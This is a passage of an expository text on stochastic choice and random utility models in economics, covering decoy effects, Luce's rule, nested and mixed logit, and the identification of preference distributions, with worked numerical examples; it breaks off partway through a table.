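The orders tod and otd also imply that everybody chooses o over d when those are the only two laptops. Some shoppers might reasonably prefer the decoy for its longer battery life. Changing the first order to tdo allows for this without changing the choices from the other menus. Observing choices from {o, d} would show which version is right.

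A more useful consequence of Modal Regularity for a seller is that if nobody ever chooses t over o, no decoy can create demand for t. A decoy can only change how often people act on a preference they already have. This is hard to test, because no purchases in 100 choices is still compatible with a true probability of up to about 3 percent.

The model doesn't predict the size or direction of a decoy's effect. If d lowered the share of t to 0.35 or left it at 0.50, we could set α to 0.35 or 0.50. Manzini and Mariotti call the changing weights a "catch-all" for whatever factors affect choice, and present it as an advantage that the same mechanism works for every kind of decoy. But this flexibility also means that a seller can't use the model to predict which decoys will work.

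This matters because experiments sometimes find no context effect, or a reversed one. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* (2023) proposes a model of how attention moves during a decision, partly to explain these inconsistent results. In a reanalysis of published data, the model's spatial attention component captured effects of the order in which options appear. Such a model could help explain why α rises in one experiment and falls in another.

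Another possible explanation is that decoys change which attributes people consider. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), choice probabilities depend on a set of attributes as well as on the menu. If the set stays the same, the model satisfies Regularity, so it can produce the attraction effect only if the set changes when the decoy is added. An experimenter who controls which attributes people see could therefore test this explanation.

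A person with only one preference order can also produce the laptop table. In *A Random Attention Model* (2017), people choose the best option they notice, and the probability of noticing exactly a given set of options cannot fall when other options leave the menu. Suppose a shopper always ranks the laptops tod, but overlooks t half the time when choosing between t and o. If adding the decoy reduces this to 35 percent, the shares match those in the table. The decoy then helps the shopper find the better laptop, whereas on the dual account it makes the shopper more likely to act on one of two preferences, and the choice frequencies don't show whether that is an improvement.

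### Are two rational orders enough for a rational chooser?

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* tests whether one person's random choices are consistent with a single preference. For a number λ between 0 and 1, an option counts as acceptable if the person chooses it at least λ times as often as the most popular option on the menu. The choices pass the test at λ if there is a transitive preference, which may leave some pairs unranked, such that the acceptable options on every menu are exactly those that no other option on the menu beats. One stochastic choice function is at least as rational as another if it passes at every λ where the other does.

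A dual model with fixed weights passes at every λ if no three options appear in exactly opposite orders in r₁ and r₂. If some three do, and α is at least one half, the model fails at every λ up to (1 − α)/α and passes above that. This limit is 0.11 when α is 0.9 and 0.67 when α is 0.6. When α is one half, the limit is 1, so the model fails at every λ, and no stochastic choice function is less rational.

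The failures come from the middle option. Suppose a person has the orders xyz and zyx with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The person chooses y over x 40 percent of the time and y over z 60 percent of the time. At λ = 0.5, y is acceptable in both pairs, so neither x nor z can rank above it in the single preference we want. Yet the person never chooses y when all three are available.

The paper describes a politician who tosses a coin each time to decide whether to act as a committed Republican or a socialist. It suggests that most people would call this politician irrational, even though the behaviour fits a random utility model. This judgement matches the ranking only if the politician sometimes has a moderate option that lies between the other two in both orders. If the politician only ever chooses between two extreme policies, an even split passes at every λ, just as indifference would. A diner who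 follows the orders abcd and badc equally often also passes at every λ, because no three dishes appear in opposite orders.

So the ranking measures whether a person's choices fit together across menus, not whether the person has good reasons at any one time. The politician acts on a coherent preference at every vote, but nobody could use a single preference to summarise the whole record or to decide which policies would serve the politician's aims. The paper applies its ranking only to individuals.

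In the laptop table, the orders tod and otd pass the same test at every λ if their weights are fixed, since no three options appear in opposite orders. With the changing weights, the shopper chooses t and o equally often when only those two are available, but chooses o only 0.54 times as often as t when the decoy is added. At every λ above 0.54, o is acceptable against t and against d separately, but not when both are available. The inconsistency therefore comes entirely from the change in α.

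## How these models differ from Luce's rule

Single-crossing and dual models limit which preference orders can occur, whereas the rule Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 implies that every order can occur. Turansick notes that Luce's model and its variants are the random utility models researchers use most in practice, partly because their parameters are easy to identify.

### Weights and odds

Under Luce's rule, each option x has a positive weight w(x), and people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total weight on the menu:

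p(x, A) = w(x) / Σ w(y), summed over all options y in A.

Suppose a, b, c and d have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. People then choose a with probability 4/10 from the full menu and 4/7 from {a, b}. The odds of a to b are 4 to 3 in every menu that contains both. This property is Luce's axiom, usually called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The opening table for a, b and c violates it, since the odds of a to b are 1.22 without c (0.55 to 0.45) and 1.6 with c (0.40 to 0.25).

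Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, discuss another form of the axiom, the choice axiom. If B is a smaller menu inside A and contains x, then

p(x, A) = p(B, A) × p(x, B),

where p(B, A) is the probability that the choice from A falls in B. When every option has a positive probability in every menu, the two forms are equivalent, and a table satisfies them exactly when it follows Luce's rule. To see why the choice axiom implies the rule, let A be the full menu. The equation then gives p(x, B) as x's probability in the full menu divided by the total probability of the options in B. The full-menu probabilities therefore serve as weights.

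Under Luce's rule, only the ratios between weights affect choices, so the weights are unique up to scale. With four options, three numbers determine every choice probability, whereas a general random utility model has 17 free choice probabilities.

*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) reaches Luce's rule from a different starting point. It compares how often people choose s when s is added to a menu with how often they choose t when t is added to the same menu instead. If this comparison comes out the same way for every menu, and the same holds for groups of options, people have what the paper calls a stochastic preference. When the options are varied enough, only Luce's rule produces a stochastic preference.

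Researchers rarely observe choices from every menu. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) gives the condition under which choices from any collection of menus fit Luce's rule. The odds of choosing one option over another must multiply consistently along any chain of options. If 60 percent choose a over b and 60 percent choose b over c, the odds of a to c must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so about 69 percent must choose a over c.

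### From random utilities to Luce's rule

Block and Marschak showed that Luce's rule is a random utility model. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley, and later McFadden, found utilities that generate the rule, which gives the logit model.

Let the utility of x be v(x) + ε(x), where v(x) is fixed and ε(x) is random noise. The noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel, or type I extreme-value, distribution, so each is at most z with probability exp(−e^(−z)). Write w(x) for e^v(x). Then the utility of x is at most u with probability exp(−w(x)e^(−u)), and its density at u is

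w(x)e^(−u) exp(−w(x)e^(−u)).

If x has utility u, people choose it when every other option on the menu has a lower utility. Since the noise terms are independent, we multiply the density by exp(−w(y)e^(−u)) for each rival y. The exponents add up, which gives

w(x)e^(−u) exp(−We^(−u)),

where W is the total weight of the menu. Integrating over all values of u gives w(x)/W, which is Luce's rule.

A single draw of the noise ranks all the options, so the logit model also implies a distribution over preference orders, called the Plackett–Luce distribution. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) derives it by applying Luce's rule repeatedly, first to pick the best option from the full set, then to pick the second best from the remainder, and so on. With the weights above, the order abcd has probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, or 13.3 percent. All 24 orders have positive probability. *Online Preselection with Context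 Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) notes that adding up the probabilities of the orders that rank x first within a menu gives the Luce probability of choosing x from that menu.

### Unique weights, many distributions

With four or more options, the Luce weights are unique up to scale, but the distribution over preference orders is never unique. This is Turansick's Proposition 1.

The proof uses the Block–Marschak polynomials. Under Luce's rule,

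q(x, A) = w(x) × Σ (−1)^|B∖A| / w(B), summed over all menus B that contain A,

where w(B) is the total weight of B. The sum is the same for every x in A. In the flow diagram, the weight leaving A therefore divides among the outgoing edges in proportion to the Luce weights. Since all the weight starts at the full set and some of it leaves every node by every edge, every edge in the diagram has positive weight. Every order can then occur, and with four or more options some pairs of orders can exchange their ends.

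In the example with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, four of the orders rank a and b in the top two places.

| Order | Plackett–Luce probability |
|---|---|
| abcd | 13.3% |
| abdc | 6.7% |
| bacd | 11.4% |
| badc | 5.7% |

Choice frequencies stay the same if 5.7 percent of people move from abcd to abdc and another 5.7 percent move from badc to bacd. They also stay the same if 6.7 percent make each move in reverse. The share with the order abcd can therefore be anywhere from 7.6 to 20 percent. If we also allow exchanges among the people who rank c and d on top, the share who prefer both a to b and c to d can be anywhere from 31 to 46 percent. Under the logit model, this share is 38 percent, because independent noise makes the two comparisons independent.

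The weights are identified within the class of Luce rules, but they summarise choice frequencies and do not show which preferences go together. The logit model determines this by assuming independent noise. A complete table that follows Luce's rule cannot be used to test this assumption, because other distributions of preferences produce the same table.

Under Luce's rule, Suleymanov's selection rule gives the same distribution over orders as the logit model. It multiplies the proportions in which weight leaves each node, which in this case are w(x)/w(A), so the result is the Plackett–Luce distribution. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) uses a similar construction to select one distribution over orders for a version of Luce's rule in which highlighting an option increases its weight.

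### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to Luce's rule comes from a 1960 review by Gérard Debreu. In the usual version, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour, that would also get half the commuters if it were the only bus.

Luce's rule must give all three options the same weight, so each gets one third. Painting some buses blue therefore reduces the share of commuters who drive from one half to one third. If commuters don't care about colour, we would expect half to keep driving and the rest to divide between the two colours of bus.

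| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two preference orders | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Commuters who don't care about colour | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A model with two preference orders keeps the car's share at one half. The drivers rank the car first, and the bus riders rank both buses above it. But all the bus riders have the same order, so they all take the same bus. To split them evenly between the buses, we need a third order. If commuters would also split evenly between the buses when no car is available, we need a fourth, because the drivers must also be evenly divided over which colour of bus they prefer. Each of the four orders then has weight 1/4.

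Gul and colleagues give a version in which 60 percent of travellers choose a bus over a train, whatever the bus's colour. When three buses of different colours are available, 20 percent take each bus and 40 percent still take the train. Under Luce's rule, each bus has weight 3 and the train has weight 2, so the train's share would fall to 2/11, or 18 percent.

Under Luce's rule, a new option must take the same proportion of customers from every existing option, however similar they are. This is a reasonable first guess when no two options are especially close substitutes. When some are, a firm that relies on it can misidentify its competitors. Turansick cites research showing that Luce-type models can incorrectly predict how a price change moves buyers between products and can overestimate demand for expensive goods.

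### Where people go when an option disappears

When an option is removed, Luce's rule divides its choice probability among all the remaining options in proportion to their weights. This conflicts with Centrality, which single-crossing models satisfy. For three options x, y and z in the given order, Centrality requires x to have the same probability in {x, y} as in {x, y, z}. Under Luce's rule these probabilities are w(x)/(w(x) + w(y)) and w(x)/(w(x) + w(y) + w(z)), and the second is always smaller. A complete table for three or more options therefore cannot fit both Luce's rule and a single-crossing model, however the options are ordered.

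A dual model conflicts with Luce's rule because it gives a positive probability to at most two options in any menu, while Luce's rule gives one to every option. Suppose the survey in the earlier phone example compares the phone with each rival, but not the two rivals with each other. The models then imply these shares for the phone when all three are on sale.

| Share against the old rival, share against the new one | Dual model | Luce's rule | Any random utility model |
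|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 60% | 43% | 20% to 60% |
| 60%, 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% to 40% |

The properties that Manzini and Mariotti call Constant Expansion and Negative Expansion give the dual predictions. Under Luce's rule, the phone loses some buyers to each rival in both cases.

The models can agree on choices from pairs. For example, an even mix of the orders abc and cba matches Luce's rule with equal weights on every pair. The two differ only on the full menu, where b is chosen one third of the time under Luce's rule and never under the mix. When the two orders have unequal weights, choices from the three pairs are enough to separate the models. Suppose 60 percent choose a over b, 60 percent choose b over c, and 60 percent choose a over c. A mix of 60 percent abc and 40 percent cba fits these data, but Luce's rule would require 69 percent to choose a over c.

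### When some options are never chosen

These conflicts depend on Luce's assumption that every option on a menu has a positive probability of being chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop this assumption but keep the choice axiom. They prove that a complete table satisfies the axiom exactly when people choose in two steps. The options fall into ranked classes. People first discard every option outside the highest-ranked class on the menu, then apply Luce's rule to the options that remain.

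The canteen's table follows this version of Luce's rule. The hot dishes form the upper class, with weights 3 for a and 2 for b, and the salads form the lower class, with weights 3 for c and 2 for d. The same table also comes from a dual model with the orders abcd and badc. If 70 percent chose a over b instead, the table would still follow the rule, with weights 7 and 3 for the hot dishes, but no dual model with fixed weights would fit it, as shown earlier.

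A table fits both models if and only if no class contains more than two options and every class of two splits in the same proportions.

However, the models explain the canteen's original table differently. In the dual model, 60 percent of the diners have the order abcd, whereas with independent noise within each class, only 36 percent do.

We can't tell from the choice frequencies how a hot dish's weight compares with a salad's, because people never choose between classes at random. We could multiply both salad weights by 100 without changing any choice frequency. The weights are therefore unique up to a separate scale for each class. The distribution over preference orders is unique only if at most one class has more than one option, and that class has no more than three.

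Vanishing noise is one reason people might choose this way. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suppose that each option's utility is a fixed part plus noise multiplied by a small number λ. As λ approaches zero, differences in the fixed part determine every choice between classes. When options have equal fixed parts, the noise determines the choice however small it is, and options with higher average noise are chosen more often. They also construct such utilities without taking a limit, by confining the noise to ranges so narrow that the utilities of different classes never overlap.

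Every table that follows this version comes from some distribution over preference orders, but many random utility models violate it, including the one behind the opening table. In *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, Caliari and Petri (2025) repeat a description of this version as indistinguishable from the random utility model, but that is true only in the first direction.

### Dominance without classes

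Ranked classes cannot represent some patterns of choice. In *General Luce Model*, Echenique and Saito (2017) describe Alice, who usually chooses wine over beer and beer over soda, but sometimes makes the opposite choice in each pair. She never chooses soda over wine. Beer would have to be in the same class as both wine and soda, but wine and soda would have to be in different classes, which is impossible.

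Their two-stage Luce model replaces the classes with a dominance relation. Wine dominates soda, so Alice ignores soda whenever wine is available, and she applies Luce's rule to the drinks that nothing else on the menu dominates. The most general version lets the set of options she considers depend on the menu in any way. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* explains that this set can be seen as the result of a first round of choice or as the options that get her attention.

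The two-stage model fits the population in which 60 percent have the order abcd and 40 percent have bcda. Everyone ranks b above c and c above d, so b dominates c and d, and c dominates d. Option a has weight 3, and the others have weight 2. From the full menu, only a and b remain, and they are chosen with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The version with ranked classes does not fit these choice probabilities, because a is sometimes chosen over b and sometimes not, and likewise for a and c, but b is always chosen over c.

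The general model doesn't contain every dual model. If the orders abc and cba have weights 0.6 and 0.4, the odds of choosing a over b, b over c, and a over c are all 1.5. Luce weights would require the odds of a over c to be the product of the other two, 2.25, so no Luce weights work. If any two orders have equal weights, people choose either one option with certainty or two options half the time each, so equal Luce weights always work.

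Echenique and Saito also show that the data identify the set of options considered from each menu, which is the set that people sometimes choose. The data identify the ratio of two options' weights if people sometimes choose both from the same menu. Otherwise a chain of such comparisons may give it. If Alice chooses wine over beer with odds of 3 to 2, and beer over soda with odds of 4 to 3, wine has twice the weight of soda. We need beer for this comparison because she never chooses soda when wine is available.

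In a more restrictive version, the threshold Luce model, one option dominates another whenever its weight is more than a fixed multiple of the other's. Alice's choices show only that this multiple is at least 1.5, since wine does not dominate beer, and less than 2, since wine dominates soda.

These models need not be random utility models. Suppose wine has weight 6, beer has weight 4, and three soft drinks have weight 3 each. Without wine, Alice chooses beer with probability 4/13, or 31 percent. Adding wine eliminates all three soft drinks and raises beer's probability to 4/10, or 40 percent, which violates Regularity. In the two-stage model, the violation would disappear if wine had a weight of at least 9, the total weight of the drinks it eliminates. Caliari and Petri prove that Regularity holds for all weights only if the first step sorts options into ranked classes.

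*A stricter canon* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2025) distinguishes these versions with incomplete data by using cycles of options in which each neighbouring pair appears together in some observed menu. It compares the product of the probabilities of the first option in each pair with the product of the probabilities of the second. The general Luce model requires the two products to be equal only when all the probabilities are positive, while the version with ranked classes requires this for every cycle.

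Alice passes the weaker test but not the stronger one. For the cycle from wine to beer to soda and back, one product is zero because it includes the probability of choosing soda over wine, which is zero. The other product is positive because the probabilities of choosing beer over wine, soda over beer, and wine over soda are all positive. In a study that observed only these three pairs, the ordinary choice axiom would not reveal this violation, because none of the pairs contains another.

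### Nests of similar options

The generalisation that deals most directly with the buses is nested logit, a standard model in econometrics. The analyst puts similar options into groups called nests and lets the noise in their utilities be correlated within each nest. A parameter τ, between 0 and 1, is lower when the correlation is stronger. If N is the part of a nest that is on the menu, its total value is

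V(N) = (Σ w(y)^(1/τ))^τ, summed over all y in N.

People first choose a nest with probability equal to its share of the total value. They then choose an option y within that nest with probability proportional to w(y)^(1/τ). When τ is 1, this is Luce's rule.

In the bus example, all weights are 1 and the two buses form a nest with value 2^τ, so the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^τ). This share is one third when τ is 1 and approaches one half as τ approaches 0. If adding the blue bus reduced the car's share from 50 to 40 percent, the odds of choosing a bus over the car would be 1.5, so τ would be about 0.58.

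If the analyst has specified the nests correctly, a complete table determines the weights up to scale. It also determines τ for every nest that contains at least two options, as long as some option lies outside the nest. The analyst can infer the weights from choices between options in different nests, and τ from how the odds change when a second option from one of those nests is added. If every such τ is below 1, the analyst can also infer the nests from the data, because adding a third option changes the odds between two others only if it shares a nest with exactly one of them.

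But all this identifies the parameters, not the distribution of preferences. As in ordinary logit, every preference order can occur, so with four or more options many distributions fit the same table of choice probabilities.

### Inferring what makes options similar

Analysts may not know in advance which similarities matter to people. Gul and colleagues developed the attribute rule to infer them from choices. People first choose an attribute from those represented on the menu, using Luce's rule, and then choose an option that has it, using Luce's rule again. If attribute i has value w(i), and option x has it with intensity η(i, x), then

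p(x, A) = Σ [w(i)/W(A)] × [η(i, x)/η(i, A)], summed over the attributes i present in A,

where W(A) is the total value of those attributes and η(i, A) is the total intensity of i across the options in A. If no two options share an attribute, this is Luce's rule.

In the train example, "bus" has value 3 and "train" has value 2. Adding buses in more colours divides the same 60 percent among more buses and leaves the train with 40 percent.

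Options can also overlap partly. Suppose airline r flies to two destinations, s flies only to the first, and t only to the second. Travellers are equally likely to want either destination and don't care which airline they fly. When r competes with s, it gets everyone going to the second destination and half of those going to the first, or 75 percent in total. It also gets 75 percent against t. With all three airlines available, r gets half the travellers on each route, or 50 percent in total, while Luce's rule would predict 60 percent.

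Gul and colleagues prove that choices can reveal the attributes themselves. The attributes' values are unique up to a common scale, and their intensities are unique up to a separate scale for each attribute. But the proof requires a very rich set of options, including many duplicates and options with only one attribute. With fewer options, several sets of attributes may explain the same choices.

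Without such richness, an attribute rule may reveal little, as the canteen example shows. Suppose one attribute has value 0.6 and gives a, b, c and d intensities of 1,000,000, 10,000, 100 and 1. Someone who chooses by this attribute almost always follows the order abcd. A second attribute, with value 0.4, can approximate the order badc in the same way. Together, the two attributes match every entry in the canteen's table to within one percentage point, and widening the gaps between the intensities makes the match as close as we like. Three attributes that approximate abcd, abdc and bacd, with values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, match the table equally well.

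The same method can approximate any random utility model, and Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model. For a finite set of options, the two classes are therefore almost the same.

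## Mixed logit and the estimation of preference types

Economists who estimate demand usually allow for differences in taste by averaging Luce's rule over the population. Each person chooses according to a logit model, but people differ in how much they care about price, quality and other attributes. This is called mixed logit, or random coefficients logit. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) traces it to two 1980 papers on the American car market, one by Boyd and Mellman and one by Cardell and Dunbar.

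Let z(x) be the list of option x's attributes, and let β be a list of coefficients that says how much a person cares about each attribute. Before noise, the person's utility from x is β·z(x), which means that we multiply each attribute by its coefficient and add up. If G is the distribution of β in the population, then

p(x, A) = ∫ [e^(β·z(x)) / Σ e^(β·z(y))] dG(β),

where the sum runs over all options y in the menu A. The expression in brackets is the logit probability for a person with tastes β, and the integral averages it over everybody.

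If the population contains only a few kinds of taste, the integral becomes a sum. This version is latent-class logit:

p(x, A) = Σ s(k) × [e^(β(k)·z(x)) / Σ e^(β(k)·z(y))], summed over the classes k,

where s(k) is the share of class k and β(k) is its list of coefficients. Analysts often add a constant to the utility of each option, to stand for attributes they have not observed.

### Classes and preference orders

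A latent-class logit with two classes is a noisy version of the dual model. Suppose 60 percent of people are in class 1 and have utilities 2λ, λ and 0 for the options a, b and c. The other 40 percent are in class 2 and have utilities λ, 2λ and 0. The higher λ is, the less the noise affects choices.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, class 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| λ = 1, class 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
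| **λ = 1, everybody** | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| λ = 5, class 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| λ = 5, class 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| **λ = 5, everybody** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

As λ grows, the choice probabilities approach those of a dual model with the orders abc and bac. At any finite λ, people sometimes choose c, so a single unusual choice no longer refutes the model. Manzini and Mariotti suggested adding errors to the utilities in each of the two states, and this is the simplest way to do it.

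Luce's axiom holds within each class but not for the population. At λ = 1, the population's odds of choosing a over c are 5.5 when b is on the menu and 4.6 when it is not.

Because of noise, people in the same class can have different preference orders. People in class 1 rank the options abc only 49 percent of the time at λ = 1, but 99 percent of the time at λ = 5. An analyst who reports that 60 percent of people "prefer a" therefore needs to say how noisy their choices are.

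### What mixed logit can approximate

If the set of options is finite and each class's utilities can be chosen freely, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as we like. We give each preference order its own class, with a share equal to the order's weight and utilities that fall by λ at each step down the order. As λ grows, the probability that a class chooses the highest-ranked available option in its order approaches one.

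McFadden and Train prove a more general theorem for options whose attributes can vary continuously. It applies under these conditions:

- attributes and consumers' characteristics stay within bounded ranges, and menus have a limited number of options, all of them distinguishable;
- utility is a bounded, continuous function of the observed and unobserved influences on it;
- ties have probability zero.

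For any margin of error, some mixed logit then matches the true choice probabilities to within that margin, for every menu and every kind of consumer. The proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial and adds a little logit noise. The matching model may therefore need squares, products and higher powers of the attributes. McFadden and Train point out that the theorem doesn't specify which terms to include or how many are enough.

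### Too few attributes

Many applied studies use the attributes without adding their squares or products. The theorem does not cover these studies, as an example with one attribute shows. Suppose a shop sells three phones, numbered 1 to 3 from smallest to largest screen, with equal steps between sizes. If utility is β times screen size, people with a positive β prefer the largest phone and people with a negative β prefer the smallest. People choose phone 2 only because of noise, and its share is never more than one third.

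Adding a constant for each phone can raise that share, but the model still cannot produce some populations. Suppose half the customers have the order 213 and half have 312. With constants, a person prefers 2 to 1 if β is above one cutoff, and 3 to 1 if β is above another. Someone can have the order 213 only if the cutoff for phone 2 is below the cutoff for phone 3, and 312 only if it is above. The constants, and therefore the cutoffs, are the same for everyone, so the model cannot produce both groups. This is the single-crossing restriction again, since a single attribute arranges people along a line.

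*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) shows that, for a finite set of options, mixed logit can approximate every random utility model across menus if and only if the options' attribute lists are affinely independent. That is, no list is a weighted average of the others, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. For n options, this requires at least n − 1 attributes, and with that many it nearly always holds. The same condition applies if the noise is normal instead of logit.

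Chang and colleagues apply this to sales data for four DVDs, described by price per disc and number of helpful reviews. Two attributes are too few for four options, so a linear mixed logit cannot reproduce 12 of the 24 preference orders. They measure the error by summing the squared differences in choice probabilities, dividing by the number of menus and taking the square root, so the largest possible error is 1.41. Without constants, the best linear model has an error of 0.39 to 0.69 on these 12 orders. With constants, the error is still about 0.2 or more for populations split evenly between one of these orders and its reverse.

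The restriction also affects predictions. Without constants, no linear mixed logit can predict that more than 11 percent of customers will switch from DVD 2 to DVD 4 when DVD 2 disappears, or that more than 14 percent will switch from DVD 1 to DVD 3. Chang and colleagues give an example in which this limit would cost a shop money. In that example, option 4 means buying nothing, and product 3 earns the most, followed by product 1 and then product 2.

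| Share of customers | Order | If the shop drops 1 | If the shop drops 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3412 | buy 3 | buy 3 |
| 25% | 1324 | buy 3 | buy 1 |
| 25% | 2431 | buy 2 | buy nothing |

The shop should drop product 1, because its buyers would switch to the most profitable product. But a linear mixed logit may predict that few of them would switch to it, and that if the shop dropped product 2 instead, most of that product's buyers would stay and buy 1 or 3. A manager who trusted these predictions might drop product 2 and lose a quarter of the customers.

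Adding the squares and the product of the two attributes gives five variables and reduces the errors to zero, but the model then has more coefficients to estimate from the same data.

Checking the model's fit to a single menu would not have revealed the problem. A logit model with a constant for each option can match the shares in any one menu, even if it allows no differences in taste. If the constants can change freely from menu to menu, it can match any table of choice shares, even one that violates Regularity.

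### Products that are nearly the same

Lu and Saito (2022), in *Mixed Logit and Pure Characteristics Models*, compare mixed logit with models in which utility depends continuously on a product's characteristics, without product-specific noise. They prove that a mixed logit whose utilities are polynomials of degree d can approximate such a model only if that model's utilities are also polynomials of degree d, or can be rewritten that way without changing anyone's preferences. The approximation often requires the mixed logit's coefficients to grow without limit, which makes the noise negligible by comparison.

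As long as some noise remains, mixed logit has a milder version of the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose half the commuters have utility λ for the car and 0 for a bus, and the other half have −λ for the car and 0 for a bus. With one bus, the car's share is one half. Adding a second, identical bus should not change this share, but in the model it falls to 37 percent if λ is 1 and 49.5 percent if λ is 5, compared with 33 percent under Luce's rule.

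The noise also affects predicted choices when products become more alike. Suppose everybody has utility 0 for product x and 2 for product y, and a firm replaces y with a product halfway between them, with utility 1. Without noise, nobody would buy x in either case. In a logit model, the share of x rises from 12 to 27 percent, although x now has a closer rival. Lu and Saito show that all mixed logits can produce this kind of error, except those in which choices are purely random.

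### A good fit is not identification

McFadden and Train warn that even when a mixed logit fits well, the data may not identify its coefficients. This can happen in the canteen. One latent-class logit has two classes, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, whose utilities follow the orders abcd and badc. Another has three, with shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, whose utilities follow abcd, abdc and bacd. In every class, utility falls by λ at each step down the order. At λ = 5, the two models' choice probabilities differ by at most 0.3 percentage points in any menu. But the share of diners who prefer both a to b and c to d is about 59 percent in the first model and 20 percent in the second.

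An analyst with enough data could in principle tell these two models apart, because their noise produces slightly different choice probabilities. That would identify the classes within the family of latent-class logits. As with ordinary logit, though, many distributions over preference orders would still fit the same choice probabilities.

*A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) distinguishes two forms of mixed logit. The most general form allows any utility function, and this flexibility makes it hard to identify. Restricting utility to the linear form β·z(x) makes identification possible, which is one reason economists use that form so widely.

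### Identification from prices and attributes

*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves that when attributes vary, even over a small range, the data determine the distribution of coefficients, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that it is, say, normal. Earlier proofs for related models relied on a variable with "large support", such as a price that ranges so widely that practically everybody buys at one extreme and nobody at the other.

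A simple case shows why small variations can be enough. Suppose diners choose between a hot dish and a free packed lunch, and 20 percent buy the dish at its normal price. With a discount of x dollars, a diner's utility from the dish, relative to the packed lunch, is c + βx, where c is the same for everybody and β differs. The share who buy is the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−c − βx)).

The share at zero discount gives c. The slope of the demand curve at that point is the average of β times a number we can calculate from c. Its curvature is the average of β² times another such number, and each higher derivative gives the average of a higher power of β. If β is bounded, these averages determine its whole distribution. (This fails if exactly half the diners buy at the normal price, because the even derivatives are then zero.)

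In practice, small variations may reveal very little, for example about whether everybody in a population has β = 1 or half have 0.5 and half have 1.5.

| Discount | Share who buy if β is 1 for all | Share who buy if β is 0.5 or 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| $1 | 40.5% | 41.0% |
| $2 | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| $4 | 93.2% | 81.9% |

An experimenter who knew these predictions would need about 50 diners to tell the populations apart at a discount of $4, and about 60,000 at a discount of $1 (at the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power).

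The argument also depends on knowing the distribution of the noise. If everybody had β = 1 but the noise had a suitable distribution other than the logit one, the population would buy at exactly the rates in the last column, so the data on this one dish could not show whether tastes differ.

In *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, Allen and Rehbeck (2020) use the fact that choices maximize utility to identify the averages of the coefficients' powers, without a known noise distribution or large support. They assume that the coefficients are independent of the noise and that some attributes affect the appeal of only one good. They also need an assumption that fixes the scale of one coefficient. Independence might fail if diners who care most about price also dislike the hot dish for reasons the analyst has not recorded.

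Predicting demand requires weaker assumptions than identifying the distribution of preferences. Berry and Haile prove that large support, together with suitable instruments, identifies a very general model of individual utilities. If a weaker condition replaces large support, the data still identify demand. Knowing demand is enough for a firm to set prices, but not for a researcher to learn which types of people exist.

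### Mixtures of two Luce rules

If attributes do not vary, the analyst has only a table of choices from menus. Suppose there are at least three options and the population has two classes of equal size, each following Luce's rule with its own weights. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018) prove in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* that the choice probabilities then determine both sets of weights, apart from which class we call the first. Menus of two and three options are enough for this, but menus of two alone are not.

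Choices from pairs are not enough to identify the weights in each class. If two classes are equally large and one has weights w(x) while the other has weights 1/w(x), each option in a pair is chosen half the time on average, whatever the weights are. For example, if w(x) is 4 and w(y) is 1, the first class chooses x over y 80 percent of the time and the second does so 20 percent of the time. Choices from a larger menu can distinguish between different weights. With weights 4, 2 and 1 in one class and 1, 2 and 4 in the other, the middle option gets 29 percent of choices from the full menu. With weights 100, 10 and 1 and their reverse, it gets 9 percent.

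*Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) proves that, with suitable variation in the attributes, a finite mixture for yes-or-no choices is the only distribution of coefficients that fits, even among distributions with infinitely many types. The result does not cover mixtures that contain a class with coefficients of zero or a pair of classes with exactly opposite coefficients. Such pairs are the counterpart, when attributes vary, of the populations split evenly between abc and cba or between bac and cab.

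If the classes are unequal, three options may not be enough even with a complete table. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (Tang, 2020) gives a numerical example.

| | Luce weights of one third of people (a, b, c) | Luce weights of two thirds of people (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| First mixture | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Second mixture | 5, 5, 9 | 7, 7, 5 |

In both mixtures, each option gets one third of choices from the full menu, choices between a and b split evenly, 50.8 percent choose a over c, and the same share choose b over c. The complete tables are therefore identical, even though the people who tend to like c best are the majority in the first mixture and the minority in the second.

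Tang proves that such cases are exceptional. When the sizes of the classes are known, the weights for which uniqueness can fail satisfy a particular polynomial equation, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never satisfy it. The proof reduces the problem to a fourth-degree equation in one unknown weight, which has at most four solutions. Tang conjectures, based on numerical experiments, that uniqueness never fails with four or more options.

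The class sizes also affect how much data an algorithm needs to estimate the weights to within a small proportional error ε.

| | Equal classes | Unequal classes of known size |
|---|---|---|
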